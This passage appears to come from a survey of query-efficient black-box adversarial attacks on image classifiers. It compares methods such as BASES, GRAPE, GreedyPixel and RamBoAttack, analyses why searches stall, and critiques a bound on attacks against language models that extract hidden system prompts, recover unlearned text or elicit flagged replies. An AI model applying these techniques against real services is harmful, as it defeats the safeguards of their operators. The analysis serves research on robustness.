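| SQBA, GoogLeNet surrogate | 28.1% | 40.4% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| SQBA, MobileNet-V2 surrogate | 38.4% | 52.1% | 66.1% | 82.0% |

The surrogate helps most at the start. As the number of queries rises from 100 to 1,000, SQBA's lead over HopSkipJump shrinks from 37 percentage points to 22, and the choice of surrogate also matters less. The target network makes a large difference too. Against MobileNet-V2, SQBA succeeded on about 72% of pictures within 100 queries, and HopSkipJump reached 85.6% within 1,000.

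In *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (2026), Duwe, Münz and Hoos gave several label-only methods 30,000 queries for each of 200 pictures and recorded the median distance they reached. Their own method, DACES, usually draws 23 candidate perturbations at a time from a probability distribution, then shifts the distribution towards the candidates closest to the original that still fool the model. To save queries, DACES at first tests only the closest candidate and assumes that the others are also misclassified. Once that candidate is classified correctly, DACES tests about 30% of the candidates, and later all of them. Testing fewer candidates allows 80% more rounds within the same budget.

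No method was best on every model at every query budget. On two ordinary ResNets, Triangle Attack led up to about 3,000 queries and DACES led after that. CGBA was best on VGG-16 from 2,000 queries onwards and best on a vision transformer at every budget. But it did worst on ResNet-50 when Duwe and colleagues scored the whole run. They also calculated that choosing the best method for each ImageNet picture in hindsight would give an average distance of 1.44, or 2.26 without DACES, so the methods differ in which pictures they handle well.

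These distances cannot be converted into the number of queries needed for a success, so they do not show how far label-only searches have improved on the 2017 and 2018 averages. Park and colleagues' success rates suggest that about 1,000 queries are now enough for many small pictures.

### The goal, the limit and the network

A targeted search usually takes several times as many queries as an untargeted one, but researchers also tend to set a higher query limit for it, which complicates the comparison. On ImageNet, Moon and colleagues' method averaged 722 queries for untargeted searches, capped at 10,000, and 7,485 for targeted ones, capped at 100,000. NES succeeded more often on the targeted task than on the easier untargeted one (99.7% against 80.3%), probably because its query limit was ten times as high.

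In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) tested older methods that rely on surrogates, with a cap of 500 queries for both untargeted and targeted searches. Against VGG-19, one of these methods, GFCS, averaged 14 queries in untargeted searches and succeeded on every picture. In targeted searches, it averaged 101 queries and succeeded on 89.1%. For ODS, another of the methods, the average rose from 38 queries in untargeted searches to 261 in targeted ones, and the success rate fell from 99.9% to 49.0%.

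A tighter perturbation limit also raises the number of queries needed. When Moon and colleagues reduced the limit from 0.05 to 0.01 on ImageNet, their attack's median rose from 237 to 1,249 queries and its success rate fell from 98.5% to 81.3%. White-box PGD still succeeded on 99.5% of images at the smaller limit, so adversarial perturbations existed for nearly all the images on which their search failed within 10,000 queries.

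For example, suppose the score is linear, its slopes all have the same size, and each number can move by at most 0.05. Suppose also that moving every number the right way by that limit would lower the margin ten times as far as the searcher needs. Each wrong sign cancels a right one, so the right signs must outnumber the wrong ones by a tenth of the total. The searcher therefore has to get 55% of the signs right, and random signs would get about 50% right. With a limit of 0.01, moving every number the right way lowers the margin only twice as far as needed, so the searcher has to get 75% right.

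Hardening a network can affect the success rate more than the query count. Moon and colleagues' search failed on more than half of the pictures on the hardened CIFAR-10 network, but its median there was 356 queries, not much higher than the 237 on an ordinary ImageNet network. The medians alone would make the two networks look almost equally easy to fool, although the pictures also differ in size.

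Larger pictures need more queries because they contain more numbers to change. SimBA's targeted searches took about 25 times as many queries on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, and an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many numbers. However, a searcher who changes blocks or waves instead of single numbers has far fewer choices to make. Cai and colleagues reduced the search to 20 numbers for each picture, compared with 7,500 for one of the older methods they tested and 1,000 to 1,568 for the other three.

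### Twenty surrogate models

Their method, BASES, uses 20 public image classifiers as surrogates and gives each one a weight. For any set of weights $w$, the searcher computes the perturbed picture

$$x^*(w) = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i L_i(x)$$

within the perturbation limit. Here $L_i$ is a loss that gets smaller as surrogate $i$ moves towards the wrong answer the searcher wants. The searcher has white-box access to the surrogates, so this step uses PGD and no queries to the target.

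The search adjusts only the weight given to each surrogate. The searcher starts with equal weights and queries the target with the resulting picture. If the target still gives the right answer, or in a targeted search any answer other than the chosen one, the searcher picks one surrogate, computes one picture with its weight raised and another with it lowered, and queries the target with both. The searcher keeps the weights that gave the better score and moves on to the next surrogate. Cai and colleagues found that this worked about as well as adjusting the weights with the target's true gradient.

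With a per-pixel limit of 16 out of 255 and at most 50 queries, BASES succeeded on 95.9% of targeted searches against VGG-19, averaging 3.0 queries. GFCS and TREMBA, the strongest of the older methods, needed 101 and 92 queries and succeeded on about 89%. Untargeted searches averaged 1.2 queries, so the first picture usually worked. In targeted searches on VGG-19, it worked 54% of the time. Most of the search therefore takes place on the surrogates, and later queries are used to correct the pictures that fail at first.

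This depends on having surrogates that resemble the target. In these tests, the surrogates and targets came from the same public collection and had trained on ImageNet. Cai and colleagues also tried a label-only version, preparing a series of pictures against VGG-19 and submitting them in order to other networks. It succeeded almost every time on five of the six networks. The sixth was a large vision transformer, and only one of the 20 surrogates was of that type. The first picture succeeded against it 18% of the time, and the whole series 63%.

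BASES also worked on Google Cloud Vision, which uses different labels from ImageNet. In a 2022 test, BASES changed the top label on 91 of 100 pictures, with an average of 2.9 queries and a limit of 12 out of 255 on the change to each pixel. In 2019, Guo and colleagues had a 70% success rate on the same service with up to 5,000 queries, but they required all three of the original top labels to disappear. The gap between the two results therefore overstates the benefit of surrogates.

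The low query count also excludes the heavy computing needed to prepare each query. Preparing one query took about 18 seconds on a single graphics card with 20 surrogates, compared with 2.4 seconds with four. The extra computing is worthwhile for a searcher who pays per query or could be cut off after a few. The method is less useful where few public models exist for the task, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge.

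### Modelling the score

Without surrogates, a searcher can still use earlier queries to decide what to try next. Bayesian optimisation does this with a statistical model of the score, usually a Gaussian process. The model predicts the score at points the searcher has not queried, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It also estimates the score's slope in every direction in which the picture could change, again with an uncertainty for each estimate.

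MPD, an existing method, moves in the direction most likely to lower the score. Suwandi and Yin (2026) object in *GRAPE* that a direction can be almost certain to help and still help very little. For example, one direction might have an estimated slope of −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and another an estimated slope of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both directions have a 97.7% chance of lowering the score, but the first estimated slope is ten times as steep.

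Their method, also called GRAPE, instead ranks directions by how much the score should fall if it falls at all. For a direction with estimated slope $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this is

$$\sigma\left[\frac{\phi(\gamma)}{\Phi(-\gamma)} - \gamma\right], \qquad \gamma = \frac{\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left. The two directions in the example get values of about 2.1 and 0.21.

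Valuing a direction by how far the score should fall, if it falls at all, can also favour a gamble. A direction with an estimated slope of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 gets a value of 2.4, higher than either of the other two directions, although it is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Suwandi and Yin regard this preference for uncertain directions as useful exploration. GRAPE also limits it. Before each series of steps, it spends five queries on points chosen to make the slope estimates more precise. It then takes up to 30 steps, updating the model after each one.

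In their tests, GRAPE averaged 216 queries on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 341 on CIFAR-10. The next-best Bayesian method needed 719 and 1,123, and random search needed 1,971 and 3,222. On MNIST, replacing the five chosen points with random ones raised GRAPE's average to 371, still below MPD's 827. Suwandi and Yin conclude that the rule for choosing directions matters more than the choice of points. But their settings also made GRAPE's steps ten times as long as MPD's, relative to the size of the search space, which may explain part of the difference.

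The experiment has other weaknesses. The per-pixel limits were 0.3 on MNIST and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 limit is more than six times the usual 8/255. The paper counts each failure as the full budget of 2,000 or 4,000 queries, so the averages for the weaker methods depend on that budget. One of the figures for random search on MNIST must also be wrong, because the paper gives a standard deviation of 498, but ten numbers that average 1,971 and cannot exceed 2,000 have a standard deviation of at most about 92.

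Suwandi and Yin compared GRAPE only with random search and other Bayesian methods, so it is unclear whether GRAPE beats a greedy search. In 2019, SimBA averaged 322 queries in targeted searches on CIFAR-10. If SimBA used its usual step of 0.2 on the same brightness scale, its perturbations also stayed within GRAPE's limit. The networks were different, but these results are no evidence that GRAPE's statistical model saves queries over trying random pixels. The model is also slow to run, since its computing time grows with the cube of the number of queries.

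### Proving that a search needs many queries

Each of these counts is the number of queries a particular method used, and a better method might need fewer. Ruling that out requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no method can succeed with fewer than a certain number of queries.

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, proved a lower bound on the number of queries needed to attack a two-class classifier when the attacker sees only its labels. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the training data. After $q$ queries, the attacker must choose a rule that gives a perturbation for every possible input. The rule must cause at least half as many errors as an attacker who knows the classifier fully could.

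The proof works by counting. There are at most $2^q$ possible sequences of $q$ yes-or-no replies, so the attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ different rules. Suppose that no single rule works against more than a share $s$ of the classifiers that training might have produced. All the rules together then work against at most a share $2^q s$. To succeed with probability $1-\kappa$, the attacker therefore needs

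$$q \ge \log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{s}.$$

If each rule works against only one classifier in a million, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe this in terms of the entropy, or unpredictability, of the decision boundary. When it is harder to guess where training will put the boundary, each rule works against a smaller share $s$ of classifiers, and the attacker needs more queries.

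They applied the bound to two artificial tasks. In the first, the points lie on two parallel line segments, and the classifier gives each point the label of its nearest training example. The boundary in each place depends only on nearby training examples, so a query there gives no information about the boundary far away. The number of queries needed therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. This result assumes that the attacker must achieve some fixed share of the possible errors, not necessarily half. In the second task, a simple network with quadratic units separates points on two spheres, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

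Neither task resembles photograph classification, and Głuch and Urbanke suspect that ordinary neural networks are much less secure than nearest-neighbour classifiers. The bound also applies to errors over the whole range of inputs. An attacker who wants to fool the model on one picture only has to learn about the boundary near that picture, which may take far fewer queries. The bound also allows the attacker any amount of prior knowledge about the task without counting it as queries, so it is consistent with an average of three queries for an attacker with 20 good surrogates.

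### Information in each reply

Another way to bound the number of queries is to measure how much information each reply gives. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The mutual information $I$ between a reply and a hidden fact is the average number of bits by which the reply reduces uncertainty about that fact.

The more predictable a model's reply is, the less information it can carry. If a small change to a picture alters the label one time in 100, a label-only reply carries at most 0.08 bits, because the searcher can nearly always guess it in advance. Learning whether a score rose or fell can provide a full bit if both are equally likely. This helps explain why label-only searches take so many queries, and why they stay close to the decision boundary, where a small change alters the label about half the time.

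Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, used mutual information to study attacks on language models. Their main theorem states that finding out a hidden fact with an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$ takes at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

queries, where $I$ is the most information that any single query can reveal. They state it for any kind of hidden fact, including the answer to a yes-or-no question.

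The theorem is false for yes-or-no questions. Suppose both answers are equally likely and the model's reply is always correct. The reply carries one bit, and one query is enough. But for an error probability of 1%, the formula requires $\log_2 100$, or more than six, queries. The theorem also fails if the answer is "yes" 99% of the time, because always guessing "yes" gives a 1% error probability without any queries.

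The proof starts correctly from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the probability of error to the uncertainty that remains after the replies. The mistake is in the last step, which drops the initial uncertainty about the answer and does not follow from the lines before it. For two equally likely answers, Fano's inequality gives

$$N \ge \frac{1-h(\varepsilon)}{I}, \qquad h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

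With a 1% error probability, $h(\varepsilon)$ is 0.08, so the searcher needs at least $0.92/I$ queries. If each reply gives one bit of information, this rounds up to one query, which is correct. Reducing the permitted error to zero raises the bound only to $1/I$, whereas Kaneko and Baldwin's formula grows without limit.

Noisy replies increase the number of queries needed, but the formula $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ still overstates that number. Suppose each reply is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, so that it carries 0.53 bits. A majority vote over five replies is wrong only 0.9% of the time, so five queries are enough for a 1% error probability, while the formula gives 13. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of two, which is correct but too low to be much of a guide. The formula makes more sense as an approximate upper limit, which is how Kaneko and Baldwin's second theorem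 uses it for a searcher who repeats independent tests of a yes-or-no question until the evidence is strong enough.

Fano's inequality gives a more useful result when the hidden fact has many possible values, as a hidden piece of text does. For $K$ equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin derive

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}.$$

With a million possible texts and a 1% error probability, the searcher needs at least 18.7 bits of information, which takes at least 187 queries if each reply reveals 0.1 bits. The original formula also holds here, but it gives a minimum of only 67 queries.

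Kaneko and Baldwin measured how many queries attacks took on seven language models from 2024 and 2025, with a cap of 2,000. The attacks tried to recover a hidden system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), recover text the model had been trained to forget, or get a reply that a safety classifier would flag. When replies contained only the answer, the attacks took about a thousand queries. This fell to about a hundred when the replies also included the model's numerical scores for each word or word fragment, and to a few dozen when they included its full written reasoning.

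They then plotted the number of queries against the estimated information per reply, with both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the information halves the number of queries. For attacks that used earlier replies to choose later queries, the average slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97. For attacks that ignored earlier replies, they were between −0.32 and 0.26, so extra information in the replies made little difference.

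According to the text, no slope in the first group differed significantly from −1, but the table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The discrepancy is small, because the table lists the lowest of three p-values for each model, and one p-value below 0.05 is likely to occur by chance among 21 tests.

The measurements are good evidence for an inverse relation between information and queries in these attacks, but they do not establish the theorem, because a slope of −1 fits any formula that divides a constant by $I$, including the one that Fano's inequality supports. The estimates of $I$ are also approximate, because they come from neural networks trained to find a lower bound on the information in the replies.

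## Why the search stops short: local optima, flat scores and restricted choices

When a search fails, the searcher sees that the score has stopped improving or that the query count has reached its cap. Neither shows which of five possible causes is responsible, but each cause has its own test.

| Cause | What has happened | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimum | No single allowed change improves the score, but a combination might | Query every allowed change from the end point. All of them make the score worse. |
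| Plateau | The visible score stays the same whatever the searcher tries | Try much larger changes, or read the score to more decimal places. Differences appear. |
| Exhausted directions | The searcher has used every direction on the list | Go through the list again and try directions that were not on it. Some help. |
| Spent budget | The queries ran out with changes still untested | Continue from the end point. The score improves again. |
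| No adversarial input | The model is right about every picture within the perturbation limit | Run a white-box attack or a different search. A success rules this cause out, but a failure does not prove it. |

A search can stop short on the same picture for more than one reason. A searcher who runs out of queries usually hasn't tested enough changes to know whether the current picture is a local optimum. In a search that keeps every number at its upper or lower limit, that test means flipping each number once, which takes 3,072 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and 150,528 for an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

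### Changes that only work together

Suppose a searcher wants to raise the probability of a wrong class and can brighten one or both of two patches. The probability is 0.30 with no change, 0.20 with either patch brightened alone, and 0.90 with both. A greedy searcher tests each patch alone, sees the probability fall both times, and stops at 0.30 without testing both together.

The size of the joint effect is

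$$F(\text{both}) - F(\text{first}) - F(\text{second}) + F(\text{neither}) = 0.90 - 0.20 - 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.80.$$

The gain from the second patch rises from −0.10 to +0.70 once the first is in place. That gain would stay the same under a linear score and could not rise under a submodular score, which has diminishing returns. Under either kind of score, two patches that each lower the score alone could not raise it together, so this trap could not occur.

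The obvious remedy is to test changes in pairs. With $d$ possible changes there are $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, which is 4,717,056 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture. Testing each pair once would have cost about 11,300 dollars at Clarifai's 2018 price. Dividing the picture into 64 blocks leaves only 2,016 pairs, but the searcher could still miss a combination of three, and testing those would take another 41,664 queries. Beam and swarm searches over text instead keep several candidates, so a change that looks second-best at first can still lead to a successful input.

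Whether a point is a local optimum also depends on the step size. Suppose the searcher wants to lower the score, and moving a distance $t$ in some direction changes it by

$$-0.01\,t + 0.1\,t^2.$$

A step of 0.2 raises the score by 0.002, and a step of 0.2 the other way raises it by 0.006, so a searcher using that step size rejects both. A step of 0.05 in the first direction would lower the score by 0.00025. Guo and colleagues found that the probability of the correct class fell steadily as the step grew in most directions, but eventually rose in some. A searcher who seems to have reached a local optimum can therefore try smaller steps before spending queries on pairs.

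### Scores too coarse to follow

Suppose a service rounds its probabilities to two decimal places. The unrounded probability of the correct class is 0.722, and the service reports 0.72. A change that lowers the probability to 0.721 is an improvement, but the service still reports 0.72. The opposite change raises the probability to 0.723, which the service also reports as 0.72. SimBA, which keeps a change only if the reported probability falls, would reject both changes and not try that direction again.

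Eight helpful changes of this size would lower the probability to 0.714, and the reported value would drop to 0.71. But the searcher cannot tell which changes help. If each is as likely to hurt as to help, the chance that eight chosen at random all help is 1 in 256.

A larger step can produce a change that rounding doesn't hide. If the score is close to linear, a step ten times as long changes the probability by 0.01, which always changes the rounded value. In SimBA, though, one such step adds as much to the squared distance from the original input as 100 ordinary steps.

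Another option is to keep changes that leave the visible score the same, as Zarzecki and Arabas do in their local search. The search then accepts both helpful and harmful changes, so the picture drifts until the reported score moves. If each proposal takes one query and is equally likely to raise or lower the true probability by 0.001, getting from 0.722 to a report of 0.71 takes 104 queries on average. With exact scores, the same eight-step drop would take about 12.

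Label-only access is the extreme case of flat scores, because the visible output changes only at the boundary between classes. Random error can also stall a search, but then repeating the same query may give different scores.

### When the directions run out

SimBA uses each direction once, with a fixed step $\epsilon$. If the score is linear with gradient $g$, the most it can fall over a list of directions $Q$ is

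$$\epsilon \sum_{q \in Q} |g \cdot q|.$$

Suppose the list has 2,000 directions that each lower the margin by 0.0004. Using all of them lowers it by 0.8, which is not enough if the margin started at 0.9. The searcher has not reached a local optimum, because any direction outside the list with a non-zero slope would still lower the margin. Adding 600 directions that each lower it by 0.0002 would bring the total reduction to 0.92, and the search would succeed.

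Guo and colleagues' targeted searches on ImageNet seem to show this effect. The low-frequency version failed on about 2.5% of pictures after 60,000 queries (or 3.5%, going by the 96.5% success rate in their table), but the single-pixel version succeeded on those pictures. Adversarial inputs therefore existed for them, although neither version tightly limited the size of the perturbation.

However, the comparison does not fully separate the effect of the choice of directions from the effect of the limit on iterations. The low-frequency version added higher frequencies whenever it ran out of directions to try, and the complete set of waves can build any picture that single pixels can. Each search had at most 30,000 iterations, enough to try about a fifth of the 150,528 directions. The failed searches might have succeeded with the higher frequencies if they had continued. Guo and colleagues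 suggest choosing the range of frequencies separately for each picture, but leave the method for future work.

Wang and colleagues gave clearer evidence by restricting GreedyPixel, their one-pixel-at-a-time search, to the highest-ranked pixels of each CIFAR-10 picture and letting it go over those pixels repeatedly. It succeeded on 29.9% of pictures with the top 10% of pixels, 86.1% with the top 30%, 97.6% with the top half and 100% with all of them.

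A shortage of queries can't explain GreedyPixel's low success rate when it may change only 10% of the pixels. A pass over those pixels takes about 820 queries, so the usual budget of 20,000 would cover about 24 passes. Ranking the pixels by the target model's gradient, which requires white-box access, raised the success rate to only 50.3%. Many pictures may have no adversarial input that changes so few pixels by at most 4 out of 255, even though they have one that changes more pixels.

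### Tighter limits and the same budget

Moon and colleagues ran their block search on ImageNet with three perturbation limits and the same cap of 10,000 queries. They retuned NES and Bandits for the smaller limits. The table gives success rates, with white-box PGD for comparison.

| Limit | PGD | Block search | Bandits | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 80.3% |
| 0.03 | 99.9% | 95.9% | 91.3% | 74.8% |
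| 0.01 | 99.5% | 81.3% | 72.4% | 48.2% |

PGD's success rates show that adversarial inputs existed in almost all the cases where the block search failed at the smallest limit. The block sizes suggest that these searches ran out of queries. Testing every block that is 32, 16 or 8 pixels wide takes at least 192 + 768 + 3,072 = 4,032 queries. The next pass has 12,288 blocks, each 4 pixels wide, which is more than the whole query budget could cover. Every failed search must therefore have stopped before testing all of them. Some might have reached a local optimum with more queries, but the experiment cannot show this.

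PGD is less useful for showing that no adversarial input exists, since the block search did slightly better than PGD on the hardened CIFAR-10 network. With a linear score, the searcher could prove that the margin can't reach zero by adding up the absolute slopes and multiplying by the limit, but this method doesn't work for a deep network.

### Do different end points mean many local optima?

Zarzecki and Arabas set out to show in 2026 that the search for adversarial inputs has many local optima. That would make it a good test for global optimisation methods, which are designed to escape them. Their searcher tries to maximise

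$$L(\delta) = -\log p_y(x_0+\delta) - \alpha\|\delta\|^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for its size.

Their local search has two phases. In the growth phase, it picks pixel values at random and raises each by a fixed step, keeping the change if the objective does not fall. This phase ends as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label. In the refinement phase, the search goes through the changed values one at a time, using binary search to find the smallest increase that still gives a wrong label.

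Zarzecki and Arabas repeated the search on each picture with different random seeds. The text gives 1,000 seeds, but the figure captions give both 100 and 1,000. The runs ended with different perturbations and often with different values of the objective. They conclude that the problem has many local optima, because a local search would always end in the same place if there were only one.

A run can end without reaching a local optimum, because the growth phase stops at the first wrong label even if further changes would improve the objective. The refinement phase uses only the label and never returns to a number it has already reduced.

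These two rules alone can produce different end points, as a small example shows. A two-class classifier takes three pixels, each of which can rise by 1 in a single step, and $s$ is the sum of the three increases. The correct class has probability $1/(1+e^{s-1.5})$, so the label changes when $s$ passes 1.5. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, raising any pixel always improves the objective, so the only local optimum is the picture with all three pixels raised by 1.

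The growth phase never reaches it. This phase raises two randomly chosen pixels and stops because $s$ is now 2. Refinement then cuts one of the two to just over 0.5. If refinement always starts with the first changed pixel, the search can end near (0.5, 1, 0), (0.5, 0, 1) or (0, 0.5, 1), depending on the seed. If the order varies too, the search has six possible end points.

The problem of finding the smallest successful perturbation also has a single solution here, which is to raise all three pixels by just over 0.5. Its squared length is about 0.75, compared with 1.25 for the end points of the search, so the end points are not separate solutions to this problem. If the three pixels had different slopes, the end points could also differ in their objective values, as they did in the experiment.

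A deep network's score probably has many local optima, but the fact that runs of this search end at different points is weak evidence of that. A stronger test would continue each run until no single change, up or down, improved the objective, and then compare the end points. Checking one end point on CIFAR-10 would take up to 6,144 queries for each step size.

Local optima need not be a serious obstacle, even when there are many. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from different random starting points, all the runs reached similar losses.

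Zarzecki and Arabas also tested seven global methods, including a genetic algorithm and several forms of differential evolution, which creates new candidates from the differences between existing ones. Each method had up to 500 rounds, with 500 perturbations per round. With a per-pixel limit of 0.1, the best success rate on CIFAR-10 was 81.8%. With a limit of 0.01, the methods almost never succeeded. Wang and colleagues' greedy search succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture with a limit of about 0.016 and at most 20,000 queries. The two studies used different networks, and Zarzecki and Arabas kept the default settings for their methods. Even so, these results give no reason to prefer a global method.

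It is also unclear how much searching contributed to the global methods' successes. In the CIFAR-10 tests without a size penalty, the first success always came at 1.0. Zarzecki and Arabas describe this figure as a number of queries, but each round has 500 perturbations, so it more likely counts rounds. If so, each run either fooled the classifier with one of its random starting perturbations or never fooled it.

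### What GreedyPixel guarantees

Wang and colleagues claim that GreedyPixel achieves "near-global optimality" and avoids the local optima that trap gradient-based attacks. GreedyPixel keeps a change only if it lowers the margin, so the margin never rises. They also state that after one pass over the picture, changing any single pixel cannot lower the margin further.

A later change can make an earlier choice wrong. Suppose a searcher is trying to lower a margin of 0.70 by moving each of two grey pixels down or up. Moving the first pixel down gives 0.50 and moving it up gives 0.60, so the searcher moves it down. With the first pixel down, moving the second down gives 0.45 and moving it up gives 0.40, so the searcher moves it up. The pass ends with a margin of 0.40, but if the margin with both pixels up is 0.20, switching the first pixel to up would halve it.

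Repeated passes would correct this. Each accepted change lowers the margin and there are finitely many combinations, so the searcher eventually completes a pass without changing anything. The picture is a coordinate-wise optimum only at that point, when no change to a single pixel improves it. But a coordinate-wise optimum can be far from the best picture. The searcher with the two patches was at such an optimum, with a probability of 0.30 when 0.90 was available. Further passes would repeat the same queries and get the same results.

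Wang and colleagues also show that GreedyPixel reached a lower margin than PGD, so PGD had not found the best picture. This does not show how close GreedyPixel came to the best picture, because nobody knows the lowest margin among the $2^{3072}$ corners for a CIFAR-10 picture. High success rates do not show this either, because the search normally stops at the first wrong label, even if the margin could go much lower.

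In practice, GreedyPixel rarely runs long enough for the convergence argument to apply. One pass over a 224 by 224 picture takes 401,408 queries, but with a cap of 400,000 it succeeded on 99.9% of pictures, using 23,003 queries on average. On CIFAR-10, where a pass takes 8,192 queries, it succeeded on 92.6% of pictures within 5,000 queries and 99.6% within 10,000. The rest succeeded within 15,000, so at least four of the 1,000 pictures tested needed a second pass.

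The ImageNet results also show that many failures were due to the query budget. Raising the cap from 20,000 queries to 50,000 increased the success rate from 60.0% to 89.2%. With the cap still at 20,000, ordering the pixels by the target model's own gradient increased the rate to 86.1%. The test at each pixel was the same, so many of the original searches failed because they ran out of queries before reaching the useful pixels.

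### Larger blocks and random blocks

Changing a whole block at once can get past a local optimum without testing pairs. If the two patches in the earlier example lie in the same block, changing that block raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.90, and testing the change takes one query. The searcher needs at most 64 queries to test 64 blocks, compared with 2,016 to test every pair of blocks. But block changes fail if one patch has to become brighter and the other darker, or if changing the other pixels in the block cancels the benefit.

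A fixed grid also separates some neighbouring pixels. With blocks 4 pixels wide, about a quarter of the pairs of horizontal neighbours lie on opposite sides of a grid line, so no block in the grid contains both pixels. Blocks at random positions don't have this problem.

*RamBoAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2021) uses random blocks to help stalled label-only searches make progress again. Its targeted searches start with a picture from the target class, such as a dog, and move it towards the original, such as a car. The paper calls a pair of pictures a hard case if the search cannot get within a chosen Euclidean distance of the original using a set number of queries. In one hard case, three older methods made no further progress even with 100,000 queries.

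RamBoAttack has three stages:

1. The searcher uses an existing method that estimates slopes from labels, either HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT, until the distance to the original almost stops falling.
2. The searcher picks several square blocks at random, each in one colour, and moves every value in them a fixed amount towards the original. If the new picture is closer to the original, which the searcher can check without a query, they query it and keep it if the model still gives the target class. The amount shrinks after each round over the picture.
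3. When this stops helping, the searcher returns to slope estimation, using Sign-OPT, for the final adjustments.

With 50,000 queries per pair on CIFAR-10, RamBoAttack left about a tenth as many hard cases as HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT at distances of 0.9 to 1.1. The advantage was smaller at shorter distances, with about a fifth as many at 0.8 and half as many at 0.7. This may be because some originals have no picture of the target class that close, so no search could succeed.

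For the pairs that RamBoAttack solved, it found closer pictures than the older methods had, so those methods had stopped short. But testing a new method on the failures of older ones can favour it, since any different method is likely to solve some of them. So Vo and colleagues also collected 115 pairs that were hard for RamBoAttack and tried the older methods on those. RamBoAttack still did better on average, so it had not simply exchanged one set of hard cases for another.

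The version that uses Sign-OPT both before and after the random blocks best isolates the effect of the blocks, because they are its main difference from Sign-OPT alone. The other version also switches from HopSkipJump to Sign-OPT, which could help by itself.

Random blocks do not always beat a fixed grid when the searcher can see scores. Square Attack was much faster than the fixed-grid block search on an ordinary network, but did slightly worse in the end on most of the hardened networks that Oe and colleagues tested.

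### Starting again

A restart can help if the result depends on luck. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed to succeed at least once with probability $c$ is

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.025$, a 90% chance of success takes 91 attempts.

Vo and colleagues measured success rates this low on an artificial problem with two input numbers and a winding boundary between two classes. Each method had to find the point on the boundary closest to the original input. They ran three older methods 100,000 times each from the same starting point, with different random seeds. HopSkipJump found the closest point in 2.5% of runs, and Sign-OPT and Boundary Attack never did. RamBoAttack always reached it or came close. But Vo and colleagues note that a different starting point could lead all three older methods to the closest point, so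 changing the seed alone may be a poor way to restart.

The starting picture also mattered on CIFAR-10. Vo and colleagues tried ten starting pictures for each original in two sets of 100 hard cases. The final distances varied widely for the older methods and much less for RamBoAttack. Vo and colleagues know of no way to identify a good starting picture in advance, and trying all ten at 50,000 queries each takes half a million queries per original.

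Restarts also help distinguish the causes of failure. Suppose a search succeeds on 90% of pictures. If the failures were due only to chance, one restart would solve 90% of them and raise the success rate to 99%. If the remaining pictures have no adversarial input, restarting will never help.

When a search stops only because it has run out of queries, continuing is usually better than restarting. A restart of Moon and colleagues' search would use at least another 4,032 queries before it returned to blocks 4 pixels wide. It would also need a different starting picture or block order, or it would make the same choices again.

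## What random error in the score does to the search

Every search described so far compares scores and keeps whichever input scores better. If the scores contain random error, a searcher will sometimes keep a change that made the input worse and reject one that helped. Repeating the queries can fix this for only some kinds of error.

### Fresh noise, fixed noise and bias

Suppose the true score of a picture is 0.60. With fresh noise, three identical queries might return 0.57, 0.66 and 0.61. With fixed noise they might return 0.64 each time, while a slightly different picture with the same true score returns 0.55 each time. Bias is an error that leans the same way for every input with some feature, such as a scoring system that adds 0.05 to every long answer. The reading at query $t$ is then

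$$r_t(x) = S(x) + b(x) + u(x) + v_t(x),$$

where $S$ is the true score, $b$ the bias, $u$ the fixed noise and $v_t$ the fresh noise. Averaging repeats of the same query removes only $v_t$. Averaging over many different inputs can also remove $u$, because it has no pattern. Neither removes $b$.

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) lists several sources of random outputs, including measurement errors, a service that passes queries to different or changing models, and randomness that a defender adds on purpose. Some networks use dropout, which switches off random parts of them at each query. Language models normally choose each word at random from probabilities they compute, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and any score computed from the answer varies too. Many researchers grade the answers with a second language model, whose grades vary for the same reason.

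Fresh noise becomes fixed noise when a service answers a repeated query with its stored reply, or when a grading model's random sampling is turned off.

### How often the worse candidate wins

Suppose candidate A is truly better than candidate B by a gap $\Delta$, and each reading has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two readings is then Gaussian with mean $\Delta$. Its variance is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2$, so its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. The searcher prefers B when this difference falls below zero, which happens with probability

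$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the area to the left under the standard normal curve. With a gap of 0.01 and noise of 0.05, this is $\Phi(-0.141)$, or about 44%, hardly better than a coin toss.

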